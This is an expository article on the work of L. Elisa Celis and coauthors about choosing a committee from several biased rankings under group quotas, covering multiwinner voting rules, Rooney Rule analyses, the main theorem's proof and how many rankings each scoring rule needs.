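# Selecting from Multiple Biased Rankings: The Work of L. Elisa Celis and Coauthors

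## The problem: choosing the best group when the rankers are biased

Suppose a university department has a large pile of applications for one post. Each member of the hiring panel ranks all the applicants from best to worst, and the department has to combine these rankings into a shortlist of five people to interview. If the panel members unconsciously rank women or members of an ethnic minority lower than they deserve on merit, the shortlist can miss people who belong on it. A common remedy is a quota, which reserves a minimum number of places for the group the bias harms.

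At the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Niclas Boehmer, L. Elisa Celis, Lingxiao Huang, Anay Mehrotra and Nisheeth Vishnoi presented *Subset Selection Based On Multiple Rankings in the Presence of Bias*. They asked when such a quota leads to a better selection, judged by the rankings the panel would have given without bias. They proved that, under certain assumptions about the rankers, a quota can bring the selection close to the best possible one if there are enough rankings. The number needed depends heavily on the rule that combines the rankings. For some rules it grows exponentially with the number of applicants, and for others only polynomially.

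The problem also arises outside hiring, since a "candidate" may be a person, a film or a web page. A "ranker" is any person or system that orders all the candidates. There are n rankers and m candidates, and the "committee" is the set of k candidates selected.

### From rankings to a score for a committee

Numerical scores from different people are hard to compare, even though they seem to carry more information than rankings. In *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, Wang and Shah (2018) describe a lenient reviewer whose scores all lie between 0.6 and 1 and a strict one who never goes above 0.4. Correcting for such habits is difficult. Wang and Shah cite John Langford, a programme chair of ICML in 2012, who experimented with normalising reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful". Rankings avoid this problem because a lenient and a strict reviewer who agree on the order produce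 the same ranking. Rankings are also cheaper to collect, as Boehmer and colleagues note, which is one reason developers who train large language models on human feedback often ask people for them.

Using rankings is a practical and defensible choice, but it loses information, because a ranking does not show whether two neighbours are nearly equal or far apart. Wang and Shah also proved that scores stay useful however badly calibrated they are, as long as each reviewer gives better items higher scores. In their simplest case, two reviewers each grade one of two papers, assigned at random. No reviewer has compared the two, so a method that uses only rankings can do no better than chance. A method that uses the scores can beat chance under every possible miscalibration by choosing the higher-scoring paper with a probability that starts at one half and rises with the gap between the scores.

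To get from n rankings to one committee, Boehmer and colleagues borrow "score functions" from the theory of multiwinner voting, the study of elections with several winners. A score function turns all the rankings into one number for each possible committee, and the committee with the highest number wins. Three of them matter most here:

- Under the single non-transferable vote (SNTV), a committee scores one point for each ranking whose first-placed candidate it contains.
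- Under Borda, a candidate in place p of a ranking earns m − p points, and the committee's score is the sum over all its members and all the rankings.
- Under the Chamberlin–Courant rule, each ranking contributes only the Borda points of the committee's best-placed member.

These rules suit different purposes. According to *Properties of multiwinner voting rules* (Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2017), several countries use SNTV for parliamentary elections, and the Eurovision song contest uses something close to Borda. The Chamberlin–Courant rule suits a task such as choosing films for a long flight, where every passenger should find one good film. Elkind and colleagues note that shortlisting is very different. If two job applicants are alike, it makes sense to interview both or neither, whereas an airline has little use for two similar films.

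In a small example, three rankers order four candidates, A, B, C and D, two of whom will be selected. The first ranks them A, B, C, D; the second, A, B, D, C; and the third, D, B, C, A. Under the Borda rule, a candidate gets 3 points for each first-place ranking, 2 for second, 1 for third and 0 for fourth.

| Committee | SNTV | Borda | Chamberlin–Courant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 12 | 8 |
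| A and C | 2 | 8 | 7 |
| A and D | 3 | 10 | 9 |
| B and C | 0 | 8 | 6 |
| B and D | 1 | 10 | 7 |
| C and D | 1 | 6 | 5 |

Borda selects A and B, while the other two rules select A and D. Candidate B is everyone's second choice, so it gets six points under Borda but none under SNTV, which counts only first places. The Chamberlin–Courant rule selects D over B because A already satisfies the first two rankers and D is the third ranker's favourite.

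### Marginal contribution and diminishing returns

A candidate's marginal contribution is the score the candidate adds to an existing committee. Under the Chamberlin–Courant rule, B alone scores 6, two points from each ranking. B adds only 2 points to a committee containing just A, all from the third ranking, and adds nothing to a committee of A and D.

Score functions with such diminishing returns are called "submodular", meaning that a candidate adds no more to a larger committee than to a smaller one inside it. In symbols, if the committee S is part of the committee T, and c belongs to neither, then f(T ∪ {c}) − f(T) ≤ f(S ∪ {c}) − f(S). SNTV and Borda meet this condition with equality. For example, B adds six Borda points to any committee. Under these two rules, we can find the best committee by scoring each candidate separately and taking the top k. Finding the best committee under the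 Chamberlin–Courant rule is computationally hard.

With diminishing returns, how much a candidate adds depends on who else is on the committee. Under the Chamberlin–Courant rule, B scores 6 points alone and D scores 4, but when A is already on the committee, D adds 3 points and B adds 2. Boehmer and colleagues identify this as a particular challenge, because bias in the rankings may also change which of two candidates adds more to a given committee.

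### Bias in a single list of scores

The mathematical study of quotas as a remedy for bias began with a simpler setting, in which one panel has one list of numerical scores. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) used this setting in *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias* to analyse the Rooney Rule. The US National Football League adopted the rule in 2002, requiring teams to interview at least one minority candidate when hiring a head coach, and companies including Amazon, Facebook and Microsoft later adopted versions of it. According to *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias* (2020), supporters argue that the rule counteracts bias, while critics argue that it can lead to poorer selections. The dispute continues in football, where Rhim, Kahler and Reid (2026), in *‘I don’t want to be the Rooney’*, describe a rule "at a crossroads" after a lawsuit by the coach Brian Flores.

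In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, every candidate has a true value, such as a scientist's future citations, and the values in the advantaged and disadvantaged groups come from the same distribution. The panel sees the advantaged group's values correctly but multiplies each value in the disadvantaged group by a number θ between 0 and 1. It then picks the k candidates who look best. If none of them is from the disadvantaged group, the Rooney Rule requires the panel to replace the last of the k with the disadvantaged candidate it ranks highest. Because θ is the same for the whole group, the panel still ranks the group's members in the right order, so the candidate who comes in is the best in that group. That candidate may or may not be better than the one who drops out.

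In most of the paper, the values follow a power law: the chance that a value is at least t equals 1/t^a for some a above 1, so a few candidates are worth far more than the rest. Suppose there are two places and the bias is so extreme that the panel ranks every advantaged candidate above every disadvantaged one. Let z be the expected value of the best advantaged candidate, and let r be the size of the disadvantaged group divided by that of the advantaged group. For large pools, the second-best advantaged candidate is worth (1 − 1/a)·z on average, and the best disadvantaged candidate is worth r^(1/a)·z. The rule therefore raises the expected total exactly when r is greater than (1 − 1/a)^a.

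With a = 2 this threshold is one quarter, so the rule raises expected quality if there is more than one disadvantaged candidate for every four advantaged ones. As a falls towards 1, the threshold falls to zero, because rare, enormous values then dominate the averages, and the best of even a small group has a higher expected value than the second best of a large one. As a grows, the threshold rises towards about 0.37. For weaker bias, the condition depends on r, a, k and θ together. With two places, stronger bias always strengthens the case for the rule, but for some values of r and a the rule lowers expected quality however strong the bias is. If the rule helps with k places, it also helps with k + 1, as long as k is small compared with the pool.

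These results are averages. In the same extreme case, another of Kleinberg and Raghavan's formulas gives 1 − 1/(1 + r)^k as the probability that the incoming candidate is better than the one replaced. With a = 2, r = 0.3 and two places, the rule raises the expected total but improves the shortlist in only about 41% of searches. The average still rises because the gains from rare, very strong candidates outweigh the losses in the other searches.

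The argument depends heavily on the assumption that both groups share one distribution. Kleinberg and Raghavan defend it by arguing that in many settings the real differences between groups seem small compared with the effects of bias. They do relax the power law assumption, showing that with two places, groups of equal size and any distribution that has an upper limit, the rule helps in every sufficiently large pool under almost any form of bias.

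### Two earlier papers by Celis

Celis had approached the subject in two ways before 2023. In *Interventions for Ranking in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2020) adapted Kleinberg and Raghavan's model to choose an ordered list instead of a set, with a quota for the top one, the top two, the top three and so on. They first proved that for any true values, some quotas recover the best possible list, however strong the bias. But those quotas copy the group pattern of the true best list, so nobody could set them without already knowing that pattern.

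Their second step removes this circularity by adding an assumption. If the values in both groups come from the same continuous distribution, the disadvantaged group's share of the top of the true list equals, on average, its share of the pool. A quota equal to that share is then the natural choice, and setting it doesn't require knowing θ. For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, they proved that this quota comes very close to the optimum on long lists. Suppose that there are 500 candidates in each group and 100 places, that order within the selection does not matter, and that θ is one half. No disadvantaged candidate can appear to have a value above one half, but about 250 advantaged candidates do, so the panel fills every place from the advantaged group, with an average true value of about 0.90. A quota of 50 raises the average to 0.95.

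Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi also simulated bias in the scores of 384,977 students who took the 2009 entrance exam of the Indian Institutes of Technology. Men averaged 30.79 points and women 21.24, so the two groups' scores did not quite follow the same distribution. Quotas up to the women's share of the pool still improved the selection. This is some reassurance about the assumption that the groups share a distribution, although the bias was artificial.

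The other paper, *Multiwinner Voting with Fairness Constraints*, had many rankings but no bias. In it, Celis, Huang and Vishnoi (2018) studied how to compute the highest-scoring committee given lower and upper limits on the number of members from each group. When no candidate belongs to more than one group, their algorithm guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best attainable score for every submodular score function that never falls when a committee grows. No efficient algorithm can guarantee more for all such functions unless P = NP, which would mean that a large class of apparently intractable problems can be solved efficiently. For the Chamberlin–Courant rule, efficient algorithms can get as close to the best score as one likes without the limits, but can guarantee at most about 63% of it with them, even when there are only two separate groups. When candidates can belong to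 three or more groups at once, even determining whether any committee satisfies all the limits is intractable in general.

In simulations, the limits lowered the score only slightly. *Multiwinner Elections With Diversity Constraints* addresses a similar problem, with requirements such as a minimum share of junior members. In both papers, the limits are external requirements, and the score measures quality correctly.

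### The question for many biased rankers

In the 2023 paper, Boehmer and colleagues no longer assume that the score can be trusted. They divide the candidates into an advantaged group G1 and a disadvantaged group G2. Each ranker has a latent ranking, the order they would give without bias, and an observed ranking, the order they actually give. Whoever makes the selection sees only the observed rankings.

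In their main example, the utility-based model, each candidate c has an intrinsic value ω. Each ranker multiplies this value by a random number drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, independently for each candidate. Sorting the results gives the latent ranking, so even unbiased rankers disagree. Bias then multiplies the results for G2 by θ, and sorting again gives the observed ranking.

The same θ harms some G2 candidates more than others. When θ is one half, a G2 candidate of intrinsic value 1 ranks above a G1 candidate of the same value in half of the latent rankings but only a quarter of the observed ones. A G2 candidate of value 10 ranks above that G1 candidate in 95% of the latent rankings and 90% of the observed ones.

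In the utility-based model, all rankers draw from the same distributions. The authors' general framework is looser and allows, for instance, a panel in which only some rankers are biased. It still needs some assumption about the rankings, because if latent and observed rankings could be anything, no algorithm could guarantee even a small fraction of the best quality, with or without a quota.

The quota, or "representational constraint", requires at least ℓ of the k committee members to come from G2. The Rooney Rule is the case ℓ = 1. Applying a quota requires knowing who belongs to which group, and in an election or a hiring round someone has to fix ℓ before the rankings come in. Boehmer and colleagues ask whether there is an ℓ between 0 and k for which the committee with the highest score on the observed rankings, among those that satisfy the quota, has a score on the latent rankings that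 is close to the optimum with high probability. The optimum is the highest score that any committee of size k reaches on the latent rankings. They also ask whether an algorithm can find such a committee in polynomial time.

Fairness is used here to improve the quality of the selection, so a quota that gave G2 more places but lowered the latent score would count as a failure. Quality is defined by the score function, so the best committee under SNTV need not be the best under Borda.

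Suppose the three rankings from the earlier example are the latent rankings, B and D are the disadvantaged group, and bias makes each ranker move either B or D down one place, below C. The observed rankings are then A, C, B, D from the first ranker, A, B, C, D from the second and D, C, B, A from the third. The first places are unchanged, so SNTV and the Chamberlin–Courant rule still select A and D. Borda, however, now selects A and C, whose latent score is 8, while the optimum is 12. With a quota of ℓ = 1, the best observed committee is A and B, which recovers the whole loss. With ℓ = 2, the committee has to be B and D, whose latent score is only 10, so a quota can also be too high. Even ℓ = 1 works here only if B still scores above D in the observed rankings, which is not reliably the case with three random rankings.

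## The proof that a quota can recover a near-best selection

Boehmer and colleagues use an example with SNTV and the utility-based model to show how much bias can harm a selection without a quota. The k best candidates have an intrinsic value of 1, everyone else has a value of one half, and the bias parameter θ is below one half. With many candidates and many rankings, the observed winners are then likely to all come from the advantaged group. In the latent rankings, each of the k best candidates has an expected score at least twice that of any other candidate. If g of the k best are disadvantaged, a committee without them reaches at most 1 − g/(2k) of the optimum, which is 75% when k is ten and g is five.

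This figure is an upper limit, and the actual loss in the example is larger. A candidate of value one half can come first in a latent ranking only if all ten of the best candidates draw random numbers below one half, which happens about once in a thousand rankings. The best ten therefore share almost all the first places, and a committee with only five of them gets about 50% of the optimum.

The same reasoning bounds the loss from a wrong quota. A committee with exactly ℓ disadvantaged members leaves out at least |ℓ − g| of the best candidates, so it reaches at most 1 − |ℓ − g|/(2k) of the optimum. In the example, a quota of three or seven limits the committee to 90% of the optimum. A quota of ten limits it to 75%, the same limit as with no quota.

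### Why the order within each group matters

A quota can work here, as in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, because bias may push a whole group down without changing the order inside it. Suppose six candidates compete for three places, the rule is Borda, and there are enough rankings for the averages to be exact. A1, A2 and A3 are advantaged, and D1, D2 and D3 are disadvantaged.

| Candidate | Average latent points | Average observed points |
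|---|---|---|
| D1 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| A1 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| D2 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| A2 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| A3 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| D3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The best committee is D1, D2 and A1, with 11.5 latent points per ranking. Selecting by observed points alone gives A1, A2 and A3, who have only 7 latent points. Observed points are misleading when comparing candidates from different groups, such as A3 and D1, but not when comparing candidates from the same group, such as D1 and D2. Taking the top two disadvantaged candidates and the top advantaged candidate by observed points therefore gives the best committee. Taking one disadvantaged and two advantaged candidates gives 10.5 latent points, and taking all three disadvantaged candidates gives 8.

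Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2023), in *Maximizing Submodular Functions for Recommendation in the Presence of Biases*, identify two properties of additive scores that this argument relies on. The committee's score is the sum of the scores of its two parts, and the best choice within a group is the same with or without bias. Neither property holds in general with diminishing returns, so a rule like Chamberlin–Courant needs a longer proof.

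### The algorithm

Boehmer and colleagues use a greedy algorithm, which adds one member at a time and never revises a choice. It first fills ℓ places from the disadvantaged group, each time adding the candidate with the largest marginal contribution on the observed rankings. It then fills the other k − ℓ places from the advantaged group in the same way, counting what each candidate adds to all the members already chosen. The algorithm evaluates the score function on the order of m·k times.

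Under SNTV and Borda, the selected committee has the highest observed score among those with exactly ℓ disadvantaged members. The quota requires at least ℓ, but when ℓ is the right number and bias only lowers the group's rankings, a committee with more than ℓ would not score higher, apart from sampling error.

Under the Chamberlin–Courant rule, the algorithm can miss the best committee that meets the quota. In the earlier example with three rankings and ℓ = 1, B alone has 4 observed points and D alone has 3, so the algorithm picks B and then A, for a latent score of 8. A full search would have found A and D, whose latent score is 9. The algorithm misses this pair because it picks the disadvantaged member before adding A, and D complements A better than B does.

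### What the proof assumes about the score function

Boehmer and colleagues rule out such cases with a condition they call order preservation. It has two versions, one for the latent rankings alone and one for the link between latent and observed rankings.

The condition on latent rankings requires that if one candidate has a higher expected score alone than another in the same group, that candidate also adds more, on average, to every committee. The gap between the two must not widen as the committee grows. If the three rankings in the example were equally likely, they would violate this condition, because B scores higher than D when each is alone, but D adds more once A is on the committee. Boehmer and colleagues prove, however, that the condition holds in the utility-based model for every score function they consider. A candidate with a higher intrinsic value tends to rank higher in every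 ranker's list, whoever else is on the committee.

The other condition limits how much bias can shrink the differences between candidates in the same group. For two numbers β and γ between 0 and 1, whenever a candidate's expected latent contribution is at most β times that of a better candidate in the group, the observed contribution must be at most γ times the better candidate's. If β is 0.9 and γ is 0.95, for example, a candidate who is actually 10% worse must look at least 5% worse.

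Together with a third number, α, these conditions define what Boehmer and colleagues call "smoothness". Let M be the k candidates with the highest expected latent scores, each scored alone. Each member of M adds some average amount to a committee of all the other candidates, which is the least that member can add to any committee. α is the smallest of these amounts, on either the latent or the observed rankings, divided by the score of a first place. The published definition reverses the inequality for α, but the proof uses α as a lower bound. In the table above, the smallest amount is D2's 1.3 observed points and a first place is worth 5, so α is 0.26.

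When α is small, the rankings contain only weak evidence for some candidate who belongs on the committee, so it takes many rankings to find that candidate. It also takes many rankings to identify the right candidates when γ is close to 1, because strong and weak candidates then look almost alike.

More rankings cannot overcome a low β. If two candidates are closer than β allows for, bias may reverse their order, and the wrong one will then win however many rankings there are. Boehmer and colleagues give an example using their swapping-based model, in which disadvantaged candidates trade places with advantaged candidates ranked below them, and short moves are more likely than long ones. The example has two disadvantaged candidates, d1 and d2, and one advantaged candidate. A candidate scores a point each time a ranker places them in the top two.

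Suppose 97% of latent rankings put d2 first, d1 second and the advantaged candidate last. Another 2% have d1 first and d2 last, and 1% have d2 first and d1 last. Then d1 is in the top two in 99% of rankings and d2 in 98%. One swap usually exchanges d1 with the advantaged candidate just below. If a move of two places is a tenth as likely as a move of one, d1 is in the observed top two only 11% of the time and d2 89%. Choosing d2 is a mistake, but it lowers the latent score by only about 1% because the two were nearly equal. The result can therefore still be near-best even though β limits its quality.

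### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 4.2, the main positive result, covers any score function that is smooth in this sense. Let ε be the extra loss one is willing to accept and δ the acceptable probability of failure. The number of rankings must satisfy

n ≥ 16k · log(m/δ) / (α · min{ε, 1 − γ})².

If ℓ equals the number of disadvantaged candidates in M, then with probability at least 1 − δ the greedy algorithm finds a committee whose latent score is at least (β − ε) times that of the best committee of any composition. The small loss relative to that committee therefore includes any loss caused by the quota.

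The proof first bounds the sampling error with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent, bounded quantities can differ from its expected value. Boehmer and colleagues apply the inequality simultaneously to every candidate's contribution to every committee of up to k members. There are roughly m^k such committees, and the inequality involves the logarithm of that number, so k · log m appears in the bound. A typical error is proportional to 1/√n and must be small compared with the smallest contribution that matters, so the bound also includes 1/α².

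The next step is to compare the algorithm's choices with M. Suppose the algorithm is about to choose its j-th disadvantaged member. It has chosen only j − 1 so far, so at least one of the j best disadvantaged candidates in M is still available. Call this candidate y and the one the algorithm chooses b. If b's true contribution were less than β times y's, b's expected observed contribution would be at most γ times y's. With enough rankings, a gap of that size would show up in the data, and the algorithm would not have preferred b. So b's true contribution is at least about β times y's. The condition on latent rankings then lets Boehmer and colleagues add up these comparisons, even though the algorithm's partial committee differs from the corresponding part of M. The same argument works for the advantaged places.

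The last step is to show that M itself is close to the best committee. Starting from M, one can exchange its members one at a time for those of the true optimum. Each exchange improves the committee by at most the sampling error, because members of M add at least as much in expectation as outsiders do. Under these conditions, taking the candidates with the highest individual scores is therefore nearly optimal, which is how the theorem avoids the computational hardness of the Chamberlin–Courant rule.

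The definition of order preservation covers only pairs of candidates within one group, but the exchanges in this last step can involve candidates from different groups. The theorem therefore needs a slightly stronger condition than the one stated. This makes no difference in the utility-based model, because group membership does not affect the latent rankings there.

The inequalities in the proof also give a constant of about 256 in place of 16. This does not affect how n depends on k, α, γ and ε, but it makes an already cautious bound more cautious. For the six candidates in the table, β can be 1 and γ is about 0.78. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound as stated requires about 340,000 rankings to choose three of them. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the gaps in the table shows that 200 rankings are enough to pick the right three with 97% probability. The theorem is therefore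 useful for showing how the number of rankings required grows, but not for deciding how many rankers to recruit.

The original question was about the highest-scoring observed committee under a quota. The theorem covers that committee for SNTV and Borda, but for the Chamberlin–Courant rule it covers only the committee that the greedy algorithm finds.

### Choosing the quota and knowing the groups

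The theorem needs the right ℓ, which depends on latent rankings that nobody sees. When those rankings favour neither group, Boehmer and colleagues suggest a proportional quota, as Celis and colleagues did for ordered lists in 2020. This quota is then close to the right ℓ with probability approaching 1 as k grows.

For small committees, a quota's selection may not be close enough to the best one. If half of a large pool is disadvantaged and merit is unrelated to group, the best ten candidates include exactly five disadvantaged candidates only about a quarter of the time. A quota of five differs from the right number by 1.2 places on average. In the SNTV example at the start of this section, an error of that size would lose at least 6% of the optimum. With 100 places, the average error is about four places, and the minimum loss falls to 2%.

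A proportional quota can also be wrong on average if the groups differ in merit before anyone ranks them. Celis, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Costs of Perceived Bias in Fair Selection*, model one way this can happen, in which people who expect less benefit from being selected rationally put in less effort beforehand.

For recommendation systems, Boehmer and colleagues propose finding ℓ by A/B testing: trying several quotas on different users and keeping the one that leads to the most engagement. This seems reasonable for films or songs, where a service can repeat the selection many times. It helps little in an election or in a department that hires one person a year.

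Boehmer and colleagues accept that information on group membership may be missing or expensive in web search, but argue that it is available in elections when the groups are based on attributes such as race, gender, age or disability. According to *Selection in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (2022), when groups overlap, separate quotas for each group can leave the selection short of the optimum, while quotas for the intersections can reach it. For example, a panel biased against both women and an ethnic minority would need a separate quota for minority women.

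### When rankers are not alike

The theorem assumes that all rankers draw their rankings independently from the same distribution. That distribution can be a mixture, so the framework covers panels where only some rankers are biased, or where some are biased in the opposite direction. When the mixture combines different strengths of bias, α is the weighted average of the components' α values, but β is the lowest of their β values and γ is the highest of their γ values. A few strongly biased rankers can therefore weaken the guarantee for the whole panel.

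The independence assumption is harder to relax. If panel members confer before ranking, or all rely on the same reference letter, their errors do not average out. In the extreme case, a hundred rankers who copy each other provide no more information than one.

Mehrotra and Vishnoi study the case without a common distribution. Their setting is recommendation, where each item has a numerical value on several attributes, such as musical genres, and the attributes correspond to the rankers. The values can be arbitrary and can differ between attributes. For each attribute, they add up the selected items' values and apply a function with diminishing returns to the sum. Group membership is random, so neither group is systematically better.

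They prove that no fixed quota in a broad family, which includes equal and proportional representation, can guarantee any constant share of the optimum here. However small the share, for each quota there is a case where the selection almost certainly gets less. This is true even if bias multiplies all of a group's values by the same number.

A small example shows how bias can do this. Suppose a group has 25 reserved places, and each of its items is worth 1 in one of two genres. In genre X the total counts in full, while in genre Y only its square root counts. The best selection, such as 25 items from X, is worth 25. If bias shrinks each item's apparent value to 0.01, an item from X appears to add 0.01, but the first from Y appears to add 0.1, and even the 25th appears to add slightly more than 0.01. The system therefore fills all 25 places from Y, which meets the quota but gives a true value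 of only 5.

Mehrotra and Vishnoi compute the constraints from the data. They assume that one group is known to be free of bias. Their algorithm first selects from that group alone to estimate how many places each genre should get, and then fills each genre's places with a proportional number of items from every group. If every item belongs to only one genre and there are enough places, the result is close to the optimum. The number of places the proof requires grows with the eighth power of the number of attributes.

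They also tested the algorithm on film data that break the assumption of one genre per item. In genres stereotypically associated with men, predicted relevance scores were up to three times higher for films led by male actors, although users' ratings differed by at most 6%. On 14 of 31 combinations of genres, the algorithm's selections had user ratings at least 3% higher than those chosen with either a proportional quota or no quota.

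Boehmer and colleagues point out that Mehrotra and Vishnoi's guarantee is uninformative when rankers far outnumber places, as in an election, and that their own is uninformative when places far outnumber rankers. An election also needs rules that are fixed in advance, so its quota can't be computed from the votes. The assumption that rankers share a distribution makes it possible to announce a simple quota in advance.

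### Later extensions

Celis and her coauthors have since extended the theory in other directions, mostly with numerical scores instead of rankings. In *Centralized Selection with Preferences in the Presence of Biases*, Celis, Kumar and colleagues (2024) consider several institutions that share one list of biased scores, such as engineering colleges that admit students through a common exam, and students who have preferences among them. In one case they analyse, true scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and each group has as many students as there are places. If bias halves one group's scores, the selected students' true scores still add up to about 96% of the best possible total, but members of that group are only half as likely to get a place as members of the other group.

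An overall quota corrects the number of disadvantaged students admitted, but it can still leave them in the colleges they like least. When there are many places, proportional quotas at each college bring the total score close to the optimum and give both groups nearly the same chance of their first choice. This holds for any distribution of scores, and no one needs to know the size of the bias. The proof assumes that students' scores and preferences are independent draws from common distributions, and that all the colleges use the same scores. Celis and colleagues describe removing the first assumption as "challenging".

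Kumar and Vishnoi (2025), in *Matchings Under Biased and Correlated Evaluations*, drop the assumption of shared scores and model two institutions whose evaluations agree only in part. All candidates prefer the same institution. At a given level of bias, even a modest loss of agreement between the institutions can sharply reduce the disadvantaged group's share of places. They do not prove that a quota would fix this, but their result suggests that correlation between evaluators deserves as much attention as the strength of the bias.

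How well a quota works also depends on the form of the bias. *Bias in Evaluation Processes* (Celis, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) derives bias from two causes. Evaluators may need more effort to learn the same amount about one group, and they may be more afraid of overestimating its members. Less information can make evaluations noisier as well as lower. Noise can scramble the order within a group, so a quota that reserves the right number of places can still select the wrong members, unless there are enough independent rankings to average out the noise. In the paper's simulated selections, equal quotas, proportional quotas, better information and less risk aversion each worked best in some cases.

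Another approach is to estimate the bias and remove it. Celis and colleagues dismissed this as "highly impractical" in their 2024 setting, which has only one central list of scores. More data are available when several evaluators each make many comparisons. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes a method that uses comparisons between pairs of items to estimate a separate group bias for each evaluator. The standard Bradley–Terry model, which infers each item's strength from such comparisons without allowing for group bias, placed the disadvantaged groups systematically too low. For a given total number of comparisons, the new method did slightly better when fewer evaluators each made more comparisons, because it could then estimate each evaluator's bias more accurately.

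## How many rankings each scoring rule needs

The number of rankings in Theorem 4.2 is proportional to 1/α², where α measures how much the weakest candidate who belongs on the committee adds to the score when the rankings are biased. α stays moderate under Borda even when bias is strong, but under SNTV it shrinks exponentially as the number of advantaged candidates grows.

To see why, suppose all m candidates in the utility-based model have the same intrinsic value. A disadvantaged candidate who draws the random number x appears to be worth θx. This candidate comes first if all |G1| advantaged candidates draw numbers below θx, which has probability (θx)^|G1|, and the other disadvantaged candidates draw numbers below x, which has probability x^(|G2| − 1). Averaging the product over all x between 0 and 1 gives θ^|G1| / m. Without bias, the probability would be 1/m, so each advantaged candidate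 in the pool multiplies a disadvantaged candidate's chance of coming first by θ.

With five candidates in each group and θ = 0.5, a given disadvantaged candidate comes first in 0.3% of rankings, compared with 10% without bias. Across 50 rankings, there is a 45% chance that none of the five disadvantaged candidates ever comes first. With 25 candidates in each group and the same θ, a disadvantaged candidate comes first only about once in 67 million rankings. SNTV counts only first places, so it gives almost no information about which disadvantaged candidates are good. Mild bias has a much smaller effect. With θ = 0.9 and five candidates in each group, a given disadvantaged candidate comes first in 3.6% of rankings.

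Under Borda, every ranking compares every pair of candidates. A disadvantaged candidate of value 1 ranks above another of value 0.8 with probability 0.6, whatever θ is, because bias multiplies both values by the same number. If these two are in a pool with 25 candidates in each group, everyone else has value 1, and θ is 0.5, the better candidate gets an average of 3.75 more points per ranking, compared with 5 without bias. The difference in a single ranking has a standard deviation of about 14 points, but 40 rankings are enough to put the better candidate ahead with 95% probability. Under SNTV, the two would almost certainly still be tied at zero after a million rankings.

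### The sufficient numbers

Theorem 4.3 applies the general result to the utility-based model. Boehmer and colleagues prove that on the order of θ^(−2(m−1)) · ε⁻² rankings, times a polynomial in m, are enough for SNTV and the Chamberlin–Courant rule. For Borda, θ⁻² · ε⁻² times a polynomial in m is enough. In both cases, β approaches 1 as the number of candidates grows, so the quota recovers nearly all of the optimum.

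The informal statement of the theorem and its summary table both give α as θ^(−2(m−1)) for SNTV and Chamberlin–Courant. This must be a misprint, because α lies between 0 and 1, and the printed expression equals 262,144 with ten candidates and θ = 0.5. The expression appears to be the factor 1/α² from the bound on the number of rankings, rather than α.

Lemma 5.16 shows that, for small θ, α is θ^(|G1|−1) up to factors that do not depend on θ. The exponent depends on the size of the advantaged group, not on the total number of candidates. If a thousand disadvantaged candidates are added to a pool with five advantaged ones, each candidate ranks first less often, but only in proportion to the size of the pool. The number of rankings needed is exponential in m only if the advantaged group grows along with the pool.

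Even the lemma's exponent is one too low, since α is exactly θ^|G1| / m under SNTV in the equal-value example. The error arises because the lemma's proof allows for p candidates ahead of someone in place p, when there can be only p − 1. The number of rankings in Theorem 4.3 is still sufficient despite both errors. As long as there is at least one disadvantaged candidate, |G1| is at most m − 1, so the theorem's number is at least as large as the one the corrected exponent gives.

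With 25 candidates in each group and θ = 0.5, the factor 1/α² is about 3 × 10¹⁸ for SNTV and about 7 for Borda. Part of this gap comes from the proof's use of Hoeffding's inequality, which ignores the low variance of counts of rare events. A multiplicative Chernoff bound accounts for it and would replace 1/α² with something closer to 1/α, which is still more than a billion for SNTV.

Under the model, even the factor θ⁻² is usually more than Borda needs. In the example, a disadvantaged candidate averages 18.25 points per ranking, 12 of which come from beating other disadvantaged candidates and would remain if θ were close to zero. So α depends strongly on θ only when there is a single disadvantaged candidate, who can't be confused with anyone else in the group.

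However, the polynomial for Borda is large. It includes the factor 1/(1 − γ)², and under the formal lemma on γ, 1 − γ can be as small as order m^(−3.5), so the bound grows with at least the seventh power of m. For 50 candidates, m⁷ is about 780 billion before any constants, although 40 rankings were enough to separate the pair in the example.

### Counting more than the first place

The b-Bloc rule lies between SNTV and Borda and gives a candidate one point for each ranking that places them in the top b. SNTV is the case b = 1. In the usual version, as Elkind and colleagues define it, b equals the committee size k.

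To reach the top b, a disadvantaged candidate has to beat at least |G1| − b + 1 advantaged candidates, and each of these wins contributes a factor of θ when bias is strong. Lemma 5.16 gives the exponent as |G1| − b, again one too low. Counting more places therefore reduces the exponent one step at a time. With 25 candidates of equal value in each group and θ = 0.5, a given disadvantaged candidate scores a point this often:

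| Places counted (b) | Without bias | With bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (SNTV) | 2% of rankings | 1 in 1.7 billion |
| 5 | 10% of rankings | 1 in 85,000 |
| 10 | 20% of rankings | 1 in 210 |
| 20 | 40% of rankings | 1 in 5 |

A department that shortlists ten of 50 applicants by counting top-ten places therefore needs far fewer rankings than one that counts first places. But if the committee is a small part of a large pool, the exponent is still large when b = k.

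Similar results exist for rankings that are noisy but not biased against a group. In *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?*, Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2015) study how many votes a rule needs to recover the whole of a single true order. They use the Mallows model, in which each voter gets each pairwise comparison right with the same probability, above one half, and starts again if the answers are circular. Plurality, which orders alternatives by first places, needs exponentially many votes. A family of rules based on majority comparisons between pairs needs a number that grows only with the logarithm of the number of alternatives, and no rule can do better.

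The cause is the same as for SNTV. If voters get each comparison right two times in three, the weakest of ten alternatives comes first in about one in a thousand rankings, so ordering the weakest alternatives by how often they come first takes a great many rankings.

Counting more places does not remove this difficulty. In *Learning a Ground Truth Ranking Using Noisy Approval Votes*, Caragiannis and Micha (2017) prove that recovering the true order takes exponentially many votes if every voter approves the same number of alternatives, whatever that number is. When two alternatives are both far above or both far below the cut-off, they usually fall on the same side of it, so votes seldom separate them. This task is harder than choosing a committee because the whole order must be right.

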